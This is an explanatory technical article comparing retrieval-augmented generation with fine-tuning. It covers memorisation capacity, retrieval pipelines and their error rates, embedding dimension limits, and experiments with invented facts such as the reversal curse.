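# Retrieval augmentation versus fine-tuning for grounding language models: overfitting, generalisation and retrieval errors

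## Two ways to give a language model information it lacks

A language model is a neural network that reads text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. That text ends at some date and leaves out whatever the developers could not collect, so the model has no information about last week's events or a company's internal manuals. There are two main ways to supply it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant text when a question comes in and places it in the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new material, which changes the model itself.

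RAG fails when the search returns the wrong text, and fine-tuning fails when the model memorises the wording of its training material without learning to apply it. Suppose a shop's handbook gives customers 45 days to return the K-40 kettle. A RAG system may fetch the page about a different kettle. A fine-tuned model may complete the handbook's sentence word for word but still give the wrong answer when a customer asks to return a K-40 bought six weeks ago.

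### Information in the weights and in the prompt

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) places factual knowledge mainly in the feedforward layers (also called MLPs), which process the model's internal representation of each token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simplified example in which one unit in such a layer becomes active when the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, another represents "in San Francisco", and a single large weight between them stores the fact.

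In real networks, though, many facts share the same weights. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, treat the layer as a lookup table in which a vector for the subject (the key) should produce a vector for the answer (the value). A fact counts as stored if the right value scores higher than every wrong one, and its margin is the size of that lead. The layer receives a noisy version of the key from attention, the mechanism that carries information between positions in the text. When the researchers put a fact-storing layer into a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) and surrounded the keys with junk tokens, recall lagged behind storage until the margins were well above zero. So a model can fail to recall a fact stored in its weights, a failure that Jurafsky and Martin also describe in large models. Knowledge in weights is also hard to update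 and to trace to a source, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out.

In-context learning means using facts or examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The model reads the prompt through attention, and part of this process looks much like copying. *DySCO* (2026) describes "retrieval heads", fewer than 5% of a model's attention heads, which focus on an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to write. Because the weights don't change, each new conversation needs the same text again.

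### The retrieval pipeline

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave RAG its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a retriever that searched an index of Wikipedia to a generator that wrote the answer, and trained the two together on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Developers now often use a ready-made retriever and generator without training them together.

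*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into an offline stage, which prepares the collection, and an online stage, which runs for each question. The first two steps below are offline.

1. Split the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used pieces of 1,000 tokens with an overlap of 300, which makes it less likely that a cut separates a sentence from its context.
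2. Embed each passage. An encoder network turns it into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. An index stores the results.
3. Search. An encoder turns the question into a vector $q$ as well, and the system ranks each passage vector $d$ by the dot product $q \cdot d$. The older alternative, BM25, scores the words that question and passage share and gives rare words more weight. It finds nothing when the customer writes "send back" and the handbook has only "return".
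4. Rerank. The search in step 3 encodes question and passage separately, which is fast but crude. A slower network can read the two together and rescore the leading candidates. Yang and colleagues fetched 20 passages this way and kept 4.
5. Place the top $k$ passages in the prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
6. Generate the answer, ideally with a citation.

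Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking when *The Magic Flute* premiered. The retriever returns passages about the opera, and the model answers 1791 and cites the page. In newer, agent-based systems, the model also decides whether to search and which collection to use.

Evidence can be lost well before the last step. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several ways this happens: splitting documents separates evidence that belongs together, the top $k$ passages may not cover everything the question requires, and the prompt has room for only a limited number of passages. Retrieval recall, the share of questions for which the needed evidence is among the top $k$ passages, measures this loss. Lewis and colleagues checked a similar measure on FEVER, a collection of claims to verify against Wikipedia. The first result came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence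 in 71% of cases, and at least one of the first ten did in 90%. They matched only article titles, so the passage that settled the claim may have been missing more often than these figures suggest.

"Recall" has another meaning in search research. Jurafsky and Martin define it as the share of all relevant documents that the system returns. If a collection contains nine relevant documents and the system returns one, recall in their sense is 0.11, but the per-question measure counts a full success if that one document is enough to answer the question.

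### Documents and worked examples

Everything so far concerns documents, which supply facts. A retriever can also fetch worked examples, which show how to do a task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, survey this second practice. Each example is a question with its answer, and the prompt strings several of them together ahead of the new question:

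$$q_1 a_1 \ldots q_k a_k q_*$$

The retriever's job is to pick the solved cases most useful for $q_*$, usually the most similar ones.

Both practices are called retrieval, and titles do not always make clear which one a paper tests. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had a small model extract hazards, human factors, consequences and other concepts from 300 American accident narratives. Their "retrieval-grounded" condition fetched four annotated narratives from a separate pool, chosen for their similarity to the target narrative. These examples showed the model how to distinguish the categories, how much detail to give and how to format the output, but the facts still had to come from the target narrative. A badly chosen example can teach the model the wrong pattern, which is a different error from the wrong number of days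 that a badly chosen document supplies in the kettle case.

The distinction between worked examples and retrieved passages is not always sharp. According to *Dr.ICL* (2023), a good example carries knowledge specific to the query and also shows how to solve the task in general, and ordinary retrievers mostly find examples that do the first. A prompt can also contain both kinds of text, as when Yang and colleagues placed three worked examples alongside the four retrieved passages.

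### Kinds of fine-tuning

Continued pretraining takes plain documents and carries on with the original exercise of predicting the next token. For a text of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, training adjusts the weights to lower

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

a sum that grows whenever the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. In the shop's case the training text would be the handbook itself. Nobody has to write questions or label anything, which is much of the appeal.

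Most models that people talk to have gone through instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches them to follow requests. *DKL* (2026) warns that continued pretraining on a document collection erodes that ability. It proposes training the base model, the version from before instruction tuning, on the documents and then merging the resulting weights into the instruction-tuned model.

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as customer questions with correct replies. Yang and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions and trained it to raise the score of the right option. A model trained on such pairs learns the format of the test along with any facts. The researchers caution that the two are hard to separate, so a rise in accuracy may come from either.

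Either kind of training can adjust all the weights or only a small added set. The common way to train only an added set is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes an existing weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 $W$ has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, the setting Yang and colleagues chose, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, and together they have about 131,000 entries, or 0.8% as many. Across a whole model, LoRA reduces the number of trainable parameters by two to three orders of magnitude with a small loss in quality, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). The facts or habits a model acquires through LoRA are still stored in weights, but there are fewer weights to store and train.

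### Overfitting

A model overfits when it does well on its training material and worse on new cases or new wordings. For a task, the measure is a gap:

$$\text{accuracy on the training examples} - \text{accuracy on held-out examples},$$

where held-out examples are ones that the developer kept back from training. A model that sorts 99% of its training complaints into the right category and 70% of fresh ones has a gap of 29 points.

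A single fact has no held-out examples in that sense, so the way to test for overfitting is to change the wording. A model has overfitted to a fact if it can produce the fact only in the form it was trained on, like the model that can recite the kettle's return period but cannot apply it.

What counts as new depends on the test's design. Yang and colleagues took descriptions of events in 2024, had two models write questions about each chunk of text, and used one model's questions for training and the other's for testing. The test questions were therefore new but covered events the model had trained on. This is a fair check on whether the model can still recall a fact when the question is reworded. It cannot show how the model would handle an event it had never trained on, which is the situation a RAG system faces whenever someone adds a document.

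A large model is likely to overfit a small dataset because it has enough capacity to memorise the data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separate what a model retains about a particular dataset from what it learns about the process that produced the data, and they count only the second as generalisation. They trained hundreds of models on datasets of increasing size and estimated capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models memorised until they reached that capacity, and only then began to generalise as memorisation declined. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. If the same rate held at 7 billion, a model could memorise roughly three gigabytes, far more than a company handbook or a few thousand labelled complaints contain. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already generalises, so the parallel is loose, but it suggests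 that a model can fit a narrow dataset without learning the general rule.

In-context learning never changes a model's weights, so the weights cannot overfit. Luo and colleagues list this among its advantages, but it does not guarantee that the model will handle new cases well. Their survey reports that on some tasks, changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from near chance to the best then known.

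### Grounding

An answer is grounded when it is based on identifiable source text that supports it. Grounding is different from correctness, and surveys of RAG tend to list them separately. For example, *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) distinguishes an answer's accuracy from its faithfulness to the retrieved sources.

An answer can be correct without being grounded in the retrieved passages. On one benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. Some of those passages may have held useful clues. In other cases the answer presumably came from the model's weights, and a user who followed the citation would have found nothing to confirm it.

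An answer can also be grounded and wrong, since a model given the wrong passage may quote it accurately. In another experiment, Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held each of 82 offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia as its index, the system named the 2016 holder 70% of the time and the 2018 holder 4% of the time. Most of those answers would have matched the source but been out of date for someone asking in 2018. Replacing the index with a 2018 copy, without further training, raised accuracy for the 2018 holders to 68%.

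Quotations make answers somewhat easier to check. Nanyonga and colleagues required their model to support each concept with a quotation from the accident narrative. With retrieved examples in the prompt, 59% of the quotations appeared word for word in the source, compared with 54% for a fixed set. The researchers note that a genuine quotation may be irrelevant to its concept, and that the model may invent a quotation for a correct concept.

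The choice between the methods depends on when retrieval generalises better than fine-tuning to new wordings, new cases and new facts, and on how often retrieval errors lead to wrong answers. We can't work out the latter from retrieval recall alone, because a model sometimes answers correctly without the right passage and sometimes fails with it. Any formula that links recall to accuracy needs both of those rates.

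## What can be proved about storing facts, fetching them and fetching the wrong ones

Fine-tuning stores facts in a network's weights, and a counting argument puts an upper limit on how many facts a fixed number of weights can hold. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares that limit with what a model needs to retrieve facts from a database. ICLR lists the paper as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

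### How many facts fit in the weights

Houliston and colleagues treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany. Suppose a model has $P$ weights of $b$ bits each. Every setting of the weights is a different model, so there are at most $2^{bP}$ models. Now count the possible databases. If attribute $a$ has $|V_a|$ possible values, there are $\prod_a |V_a|$ ways to fill in one person's record, and that number to the power $N$ for $N$ people. A model gives one answer to each question, so it can be fully right about only one database. To have a right model for every possible database, there must be at least as many models as databases. Taking logarithms gives

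$$P \ge \frac{N}{b}\sum_a \log_2 |V_a|.$$

In their experiments, birthplace has 7 possible values, birth date 16,800, current address 213 and occupation 100. One person's record therefore takes 2.81 + 14.04 + 7.73 + 6.64 = 31.2 bits. Trained networks seem to store far fewer bits of fact per parameter than the 16 or 32 bits a parameter may occupy on disk. Houliston and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li that suggest about 2. At that rate, each person's record needs about 16 parameters, or 4 per fact. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, it would need about 9. At either rate, the number of parameters needed grows in proportion to the number of people.

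A narrow dataset falls far below this limit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would have room for about 64 million of these people, so a company's handbook won't fill it. LoRA leaves less room, because only the weights that training can change count towards the limit. If the 2-bit rate also applies to LoRA, the 131,000 added entries in the earlier example would hold about 8,400 people, although that example adapts just one of a model's many matrices.

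The bound also assumes that knowing one fact doesn't help predict another. Real facts have patterns, so a model can store them in less space. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, smaller models could memorise the data. Recall also depends on how often a topic appears in the training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models' recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve in a combination of this frequency and model size, which explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models. Although it can rule out storing a given number of facts, the counting bound doesn't account for frequency and can't predict which ones a model will get right.

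### Learning to look facts up

A model that can query a database avoids the limit. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer every question of this kind, whatever the number of people or possible values. Its size depends only on the number of attributes. They show this by describing such a network:

1. Some attention heads recognise from the question's wording which attribute it concerns.
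2. The model writes the opening of a query, such as "FIND birthplace FOR".
3. It copies the name from the question into the query.
4. When the database returns "Germany", the model copies that into its answer.

The facts still take up space, but they are stored in the database, where adding one requires no training. The proof assumes that the database returns the right value for every well-formed query. It also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

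To see what training finds in practice, the researchers trained small transformers of 2,000 to 600,000 parameters from scratch and looked for the smallest that could recall 95% of the facts. Without a database, the required size grew by about 8 parameters per fact, or 33 per person, roughly double the number needed at 2 bits per parameter. With a database, the required size levelled off at around 1,000 facts.

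With fewer than 1,000 facts, the models with a database mostly memorised their training data, and on databases of new facts they did worse than a model that always gives the same answer. Above 1,000, they learned to build a query from whatever name the question contained, which also worked on the new databases. So a model can overfit when learning to use retrieval as well as when learning facts. The threshold of 1,000 is specific to these tiny networks, which had to learn from scratch how to copy a name.

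Pretrained models learn lookups much faster. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned six of them, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 of the invented facts. When the dataset was large enough to prompt lookups, the models learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps. Memorising the facts took many more steps, and the number grew with the size of the dataset.

Memorising facts also lowered models' scores on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage. Small models' scores fell the most, and even larger models' scores fell beyond about 10,000 facts. Training models to look facts up left the scores almost unchanged, but these models must write a query before every answer, and their training was sometimes unstable unless the researchers stopped it early.

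Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage partly to limited capacity, but their own numbers make that doubtful. At 7.8 bits each, 50,000 facts take up about 390,000 bits, while even the smallest of the six models could hold 270 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Pretraining may already have used much of that capacity, but interference, which they also mention, seems the more likely cause. Many facts share the same weights, and long training on one narrow kind of sentence shifts them all. The counting argument doesn't cover interference because it leaves out training.

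### The cost of fetching the wrong data

The database in these proofs never returns the wrong record, but *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation* (Lad and Hao, 2026) studies a retriever that sometimes does. In that paper, the model is fine-tuned on the retrieved data instead of receiving it in the prompt. A later section covers this practice.

Suppose the shop has 40 complaints about kettles, each with a severity score, and wants a model to score new ones. Other departments have files of 400 scored complaints each, and a retriever picks the file that looks most relevant. The shop then has 440 useful examples if the department that file came from scores complaints by the same rule, but if it uses a different rule, the misleading examples outnumber the good ones ten to one.

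Lad and Hao model this as linear regression. Each case is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, and its score is $y = x \cdot \theta^* + \text{noise}$, where $\theta^*$ is the rule and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. There are $m$ target examples and $n$ retrieved ones. The retrieved examples follow $\theta^*$ with probability $1-\delta$, and otherwise follow another rule, $\theta'$, at squared distance $\Delta^2$ from $\theta^*$. Least squares fits a single rule to all the examples, and the risk is the expected squared error on a new target case.

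Even with the right data, the fitted rule is a little off, because the sample is finite and noisy. This variance adds $\sigma^2 d/(m+n-d-1)$ to the risk, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. With the wrong data there is also a bias. The fit now aims at a weighted average of the two rules,

$$\frac{m}{m+n}\,\theta^* + \frac{n}{m+n}\,\theta',$$

which differs from $\theta^*$ by $\frac{n}{m+n}(\theta' - \theta^*)$. Write $w$ for the retrieved share of the data, $n/(m+n)$. Squaring the difference, and counting it only when retrieval fails, gives

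$$\text{risk} \approx \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{m+n-d-1} + \delta\, w^2 \Delta^2.$$

Lad and Hao prove that the risk is at least this large, taking $\Delta^2$ as the distance to the nearest wrong rule. Here the formula serves as an approximation. For the shop, take $d = 20$, $m = 40$, $n = 400$, a noise variance of 1 and a squared distance of 4:

| Training data | Noise | Variance | Squared bias | Risk |
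|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 target examples only | 1 | 1.05 | 0 | 2.05 |
| 40 target + 400 right examples | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 40 target + 400 wrong examples | 1 | 0.05 | 3.31 | 4.35 |

Fetching the right file lowers the risk by 1.00, and fetching the wrong one leaves the risk 3.31 higher than fetching the right one would. Retrieval therefore reduces the risk overall as long as $\delta$ is below 1.00/3.31, or about 0.30.

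That threshold depends heavily on how much data the shop has and how far apart the rules are. If the shop had 200 kettle complaints of its own, it would have less to gain, and the break-even failure rate would drop to about 0.04. If the squared distance between the rules were 1 instead of 4, even a retriever that always picked the wrong file would help a shop with only 40 examples, because a large amount of slightly wrong data would be more useful than a small amount of noisy data.

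Lad and Hao also bound $\delta$ for a retriever that fits a rule to each file and picks the file whose rule is closest to the target's. Its failure rate falls exponentially as the rules move further apart relative to the noise, so the most harmful mistakes are the rarest. There is no such guarantee for text, where the page for the K-45 kettle may match the K-40 page almost word for word but give a different return period. That page is easy to fetch by mistake, and its answer is wrong for the K-40.

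The linear model leaves out other things that matter for language. Its error grows smoothly with distance, whereas an answer of 30 days is simply wrong when the handbook allows 45. Least squares also cannot filter out a retrieved page because it concerns another product. The 0.30 figure therefore does not show what error rate a real RAG system can tolerate. In real systems, retrieval probably still has most to offer when target data is scarce, and more target data probably still leaves less room for retrieval errors.

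### Why lower-ranked results can hurt

Lad and Hao's retriever picks one file, which is either right or wrong, but a search engine returns a ranked list, so someone has to decide how many results to use. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025) study how many retrieved examples to put in the prompt when the model's weights are frozen. Their model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that is easier to analyse. Its prompt contains $m$ ordinary examples and $n$ retrieved ones that lie close to the query.

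If all the retrieved examples are equally noisy, adding more drives the variance towards zero, but the bias grows with the retrieved share of the prompt, $n/(m+n)$, until it levels off. The best number to retrieve is therefore finite, and to a first approximation it doesn't grow with $m$. If lower-ranked examples are also further from the query and noisier, the error can grow without limit as more are retrieved.

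A case with one number per example and no noise shows what goes wrong. Let every example follow $y_i = \theta x_i$, so the right answer for a query $x_q$ is $\theta x_q$. Linear attention predicts the average of $x_q x_i y_i$, which works out as

$$\theta x_q \times \text{the average of } x_i^2.$$

This is right only if the average of $x_i^2$ is 1, the value pretraining tuned the layer for. Lower-ranked examples are more spread out, so including them raises the average and makes the prediction overshoot, even though every example is correct. Least squares divides by the average of $x_i^2$, which cancels the error.

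Lad and Hao prove the same contrast for any positive $q$ when the spread and the noise grow with rank $i$ as $i^q$. The squared bias of plain averaging grows as $n^{2q}$, even when all the retrieved examples follow the right rule, while the estimation error of least squares shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. In their simulations, giving less weight to unreliable examples made the averaging stable again. So in this model, low-ranked results do harm because the layer can't give them less weight. Lad and Hao leave open whether trained attention layers learn to do this.

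Guo and colleagues also tested two retrieval-based models, ATLAS and RAVEN, on the general-knowledge question sets Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Worked examples taken from the training questions raised accuracy at first, but began to lower it after roughly 20 examples on Natural Questions and 10 on TriviaQA. With Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose slowly but steadily up to 40 passages, the most they tried. Guo and colleagues suggest that the pool of training questions soon runs out of relevant cases, while Wikipedia has far more text on any subject. In these tests, the warning about long lists therefore applies to worked examples but not to documents. A separate section covers later experiments that measure the effect of misleading passages.

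Regression also leaves out the knowledge already stored in a language model. *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tries to include it by treating each next-token prediction as a blend of the model's own probabilities and those of the retrieved text. The paper derives a score with two parts. The "benefit" is the gap between the retrieved text and the model's unaided prediction. The "detriment" is the gap that remains once the model has taken on the text's topic, which the paper interprets as resistance from conflicting knowledge.

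The theory leads to a practical rule for when the model would write different tokens with and without the retrieved text. The system keeps the token produced with retrieval if the model's probabilities with the text in the prompt are closer to those of the text itself than to those of the unaided model. In tests with OPT, LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, this outperformed methods that need extra training.

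The "benefit" is the weak point because it measures how new the retrieved text is to the model, not whether the text is true. Xu and colleagues justify calling it a benefit by assuming that the retrieved text is perfect. The page for the wrong kettle may be just as new to the model as the right page, in which case its measured benefit would be the same.

### Dividing the error between retriever and generator

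Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models*, compare a system with an ideal one that always uses the best evidence in its collection. They split the shortfall into three parts:

- generalisation error, which comes from training on a limited sample;
- retriever error, the loss from picking something other than the best passage;
- predictor error, the loss that remains even with the best passage.

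In their analysis, a larger collection reduces the predictor error because the best available passage gets better. The penalty for searching more text grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. But the proof assumes that similar passages lead to similar losses, and the two kettle pages break that assumption.

The split suggests that a better retriever can make up for a weaker generator. Basu and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with small, base and large versions of each. Without retrieval, the small generator answered 19.6% of questions correctly and the large one 29.1%. With their best joint training method, the small generator and the large retriever reached 40.1%, slightly above the 38.8% for the large generator with the small retriever. The first pairing also handled about six times as many questions per second.

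Higher recall did not always lead to more accurate answers. One training method consistently found passages containing the answer most often, but with both components at their largest, it reached 41.6% accuracy, while a method with lower recall reached 46.4%.

### Which documents a vector search can return

However good its training, a retriever that gives each document a single vector faces a geometric limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions $d$ the vectors need if every possible set of $k$ documents is to be the top result for some query. They require a margin: each document in the set must outscore every document outside it by at least $2\gamma$. For $n$ documents, they prove that

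$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}.$$

The proof is a packing argument. If two queries must return different sets with this margin, their vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors don't overlap. All these balls lie inside a larger one of radius $1+\gamma$, which by volume can hold at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of them, and there must be one for each of the $\binom{n}{k}$ sets.

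With $\gamma = 0.1$, returning any pair from a million documents requires embeddings with at least 12 dimensions. Returning any ten from a billion requires at least 81, and any hundred from a million at least 425. Web-scale systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. A RAG system that keeps a handful of passages therefore has far more dimensions than this particular bound requires.

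Weller and colleagues argue that the number of dimensions needed in practice is much higher. They adjusted the document and query vectors directly, without using any text, until every pair of documents could be retrieved or the method failed. Extending the trend from small collections, they estimate that 768 dimensions would be enough to retrieve every pair from about 1.7 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions from about 250 million. These are long extrapolations, and they cover every possible pair, whereas users ask for only a small fraction of them. However, queries with several conditions can require pairs of documents that otherwise have little in common.

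Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful answer in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They prove that on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions are necessary and sufficient for the largest possible margin, so the number needed grows only slowly with the size of the collection. Without a minimum margin, $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for any number of documents, but the scores may then be too close for a real system to tell apart.

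They also show that the largest possible margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, whatever the dimension of the vectors. For sets of a hundred documents that is 0.05, so the margin of 0.1 used to get the figure of 425 is impossible at that size.

Real retrievers fail well before they reach these limits. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two right documents, drawn from the same group of 46. The leading single-vector models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100 results. BM25, which matches words, scored almost perfectly.

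Replacing the items with synonyms in a 46-document version cut BM25's score by more than 89%, so word matching is not a general solution. Given all 46 original documents at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly, but this approach works only when the whole collection fits in the prompt.

Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 documents, so the embedding models can't have failed for lack of dimensions. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, looked for the cause on 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and calculated, for each query, a vector that would retrieve as many of the right documents as possible. On nearly every dataset, these vectors found at least 95% of the right documents. The trained query encoders, which turn a question into a vector, rarely found more than 50% and often found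 less than 25%. The calculated vectors set a generous upper limit, because the calculation uses the right answers, but they show that the document vectors allow much better retrieval.

The encoders overfitted when fine-tuned, so fine-tuning did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that share few words with the documents that answer them, one fine-tuned encoder found 98% of the right documents for its training questions but 25% for held-out ones. On LIMIT, the same encoder learned the training questions perfectly but scored 7% on new ones, although it had seen every right document during training. A retriever that keeps several vectors per document and compares individual words scored 99.8%.

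Wikum and colleagues also prove that some retrieval tasks are practically unlearnable. In their artificial task, the right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or an even number of words from each of several hidden groups. A small network could find every right document, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data would need an exponential number of steps to do better than chance. Under certain conditions, that includes the usual way of training neural networks. Few customers' questions have this structure, so the theorem can't explain the scores on BRIGHT, which might still improve with more training questions or a different design.

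## Experiments with invented facts: how training and prompting generalise

A model can easily store a narrow dataset in its weights, but it may not be able to use what it has stored. Researchers test this by fine-tuning a model on some facts and then asking about them in new ways. Real facts make the results hard to interpret. If a model trained on one sentence about Marie Curie answers a differently worded question about her, the answer may come from the thousands of other pages about her in its pretraining data.

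A model can learn an invented fact only from the experiment. For example, no one had written about a composer called Uriah Hawthorne before an experimenter made him up. The experimenter can also put the same sentences in either the prompt or the training data, so any difference in the answers comes from the method.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on short statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate examples, to show the model that such facts work both ways. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used, the training set had 3,600 examples.

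The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did well when a new question followed the order of the training sentences. If the description had come first in training, the model produced the right name from it 96.7% of the time. If the name had come first, the model produced the description 50.0% of the time, partly because a long description is harder to match exactly. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.0% and 0.1%, and the right name was no more probable than a random name from the dataset. Other model sizes, a second model family and a larger dataset of 40,000 examples did not help.

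The same models reversed the statement almost every time when it was in the prompt. Even the smallest, with 350 million parameters, scored 100% in one direction and 96.7% in the other. So the models could do the inference, but training on the statement did not make them do it.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in next-token prediction. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." makes the film more probable after the name, but does not require the model to produce the name after the film. If a feedforward layer is pictured as a lookup table, training adds an entry under "Daphne Barrington" but none under the film.

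Training a model to restore randomly hidden words can fix the reversal failure. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that this works only if the model has to predict the name at some point in training. Even then, the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries.

A model can be right not to swap two terms. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, the K-40 is a kettle, but not every kettle is a K-40. The celebrity test avoids this problem because each description fits only one person.

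### The same data in the prompt and in training

Berglund and colleagues put a single relevant statement in the prompt, which makes the comparison with training on 3,600 examples uneven. To make the comparison even, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or placed the whole dataset in its prompt, then asked the same questions. They scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to several options, without showing it the options. Before fine-tuning, the model scored close to chance on the celebrities and on the two simple nonsense datasets, which confirms that it could not guess the answers.

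| Dataset | Training material | What the test asks | Prompt compared with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | 3,600 examples | The name, given the description | Near perfect against near zero |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | "Femp are more dangerous than glon", reversed | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 examples | The conclusion from two premises | Prompt much better; fine-tuning above chance |
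| Invented hierarchy | 2,200 articles of 4 to 20 sentences | Rewordings, reversals, syllogisms and held-out categories | Prompt better overall; almost no gain on held-out categories |

The near-zero score on the celebrities is worse than random guessing among four names, which would be right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model always chose names that it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the description. The score therefore reflects both a failure to reverse the fact and a bias towards those names.

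The fourth dataset is closest to a real document collection. It describes 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones, so a training article might say that "gruds" (dogs) are "abmes" (mammals). Ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on this dataset, even on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped the model infer the reversed statements. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may never have seen "eagles are birds", but an article stating that eagles have wings makes that conclusion more likely. Isolated facts, such as those in a price list or a table of return periods, have no related facts to support this kind of inference.

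The hardest test covered categories for which the training data gave only the parent category. The model had to infer everything else about them from what the articles said about the parent. Putting the articles in the prompt barely helped, so having the evidence available was not enough when the answer required several steps of reasoning across long text.

In all these tests the experimenters supplied the evidence, so retrieval errors could not occur. For the largest datasets they put a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts interfered with the model's answers. Many facts appeared in several documents, but the sampling may have removed some that a question needed. A RAG system would have to find the right passages first. This should be fairly easy for a reversed question, since a search for the film title matches the sentence about Daphne Barrington as well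 as a search for her name. It is harder for a syllogism, because the two premises may be in different documents and the question may share words with only one of them.

The results also depend on the model and the vocabulary. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning did better than prompting on some of the tests, including the syllogisms about the hierarchy. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy with the dataset in the prompt fell considerably, so their nonsense datasets may understate how well prompting works with ordinary text.

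### Writing the inferences into the training data

If a model can draw a conclusion from text in its prompt, a developer can have it write the conclusion down and then train on that. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to reword and reverse each sentence in the training data. They also gave it the whole training set and asked what followed from each document combined with the rest. Adding this material to the fine-tuning data closed the gap between fine-tuning and prompting on the celebrities, and on the hierarchy, fine-tuning often did better than prompting. It even improved answers to reworded questions that needed no reversal or inference.

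Splitting the enlarged documents into single sentences also helped. When a document states a fact twice, the model can predict the second statement from the first, so it learns little from the second. When each sentence is a separate example, the model has to produce the fact without that help.

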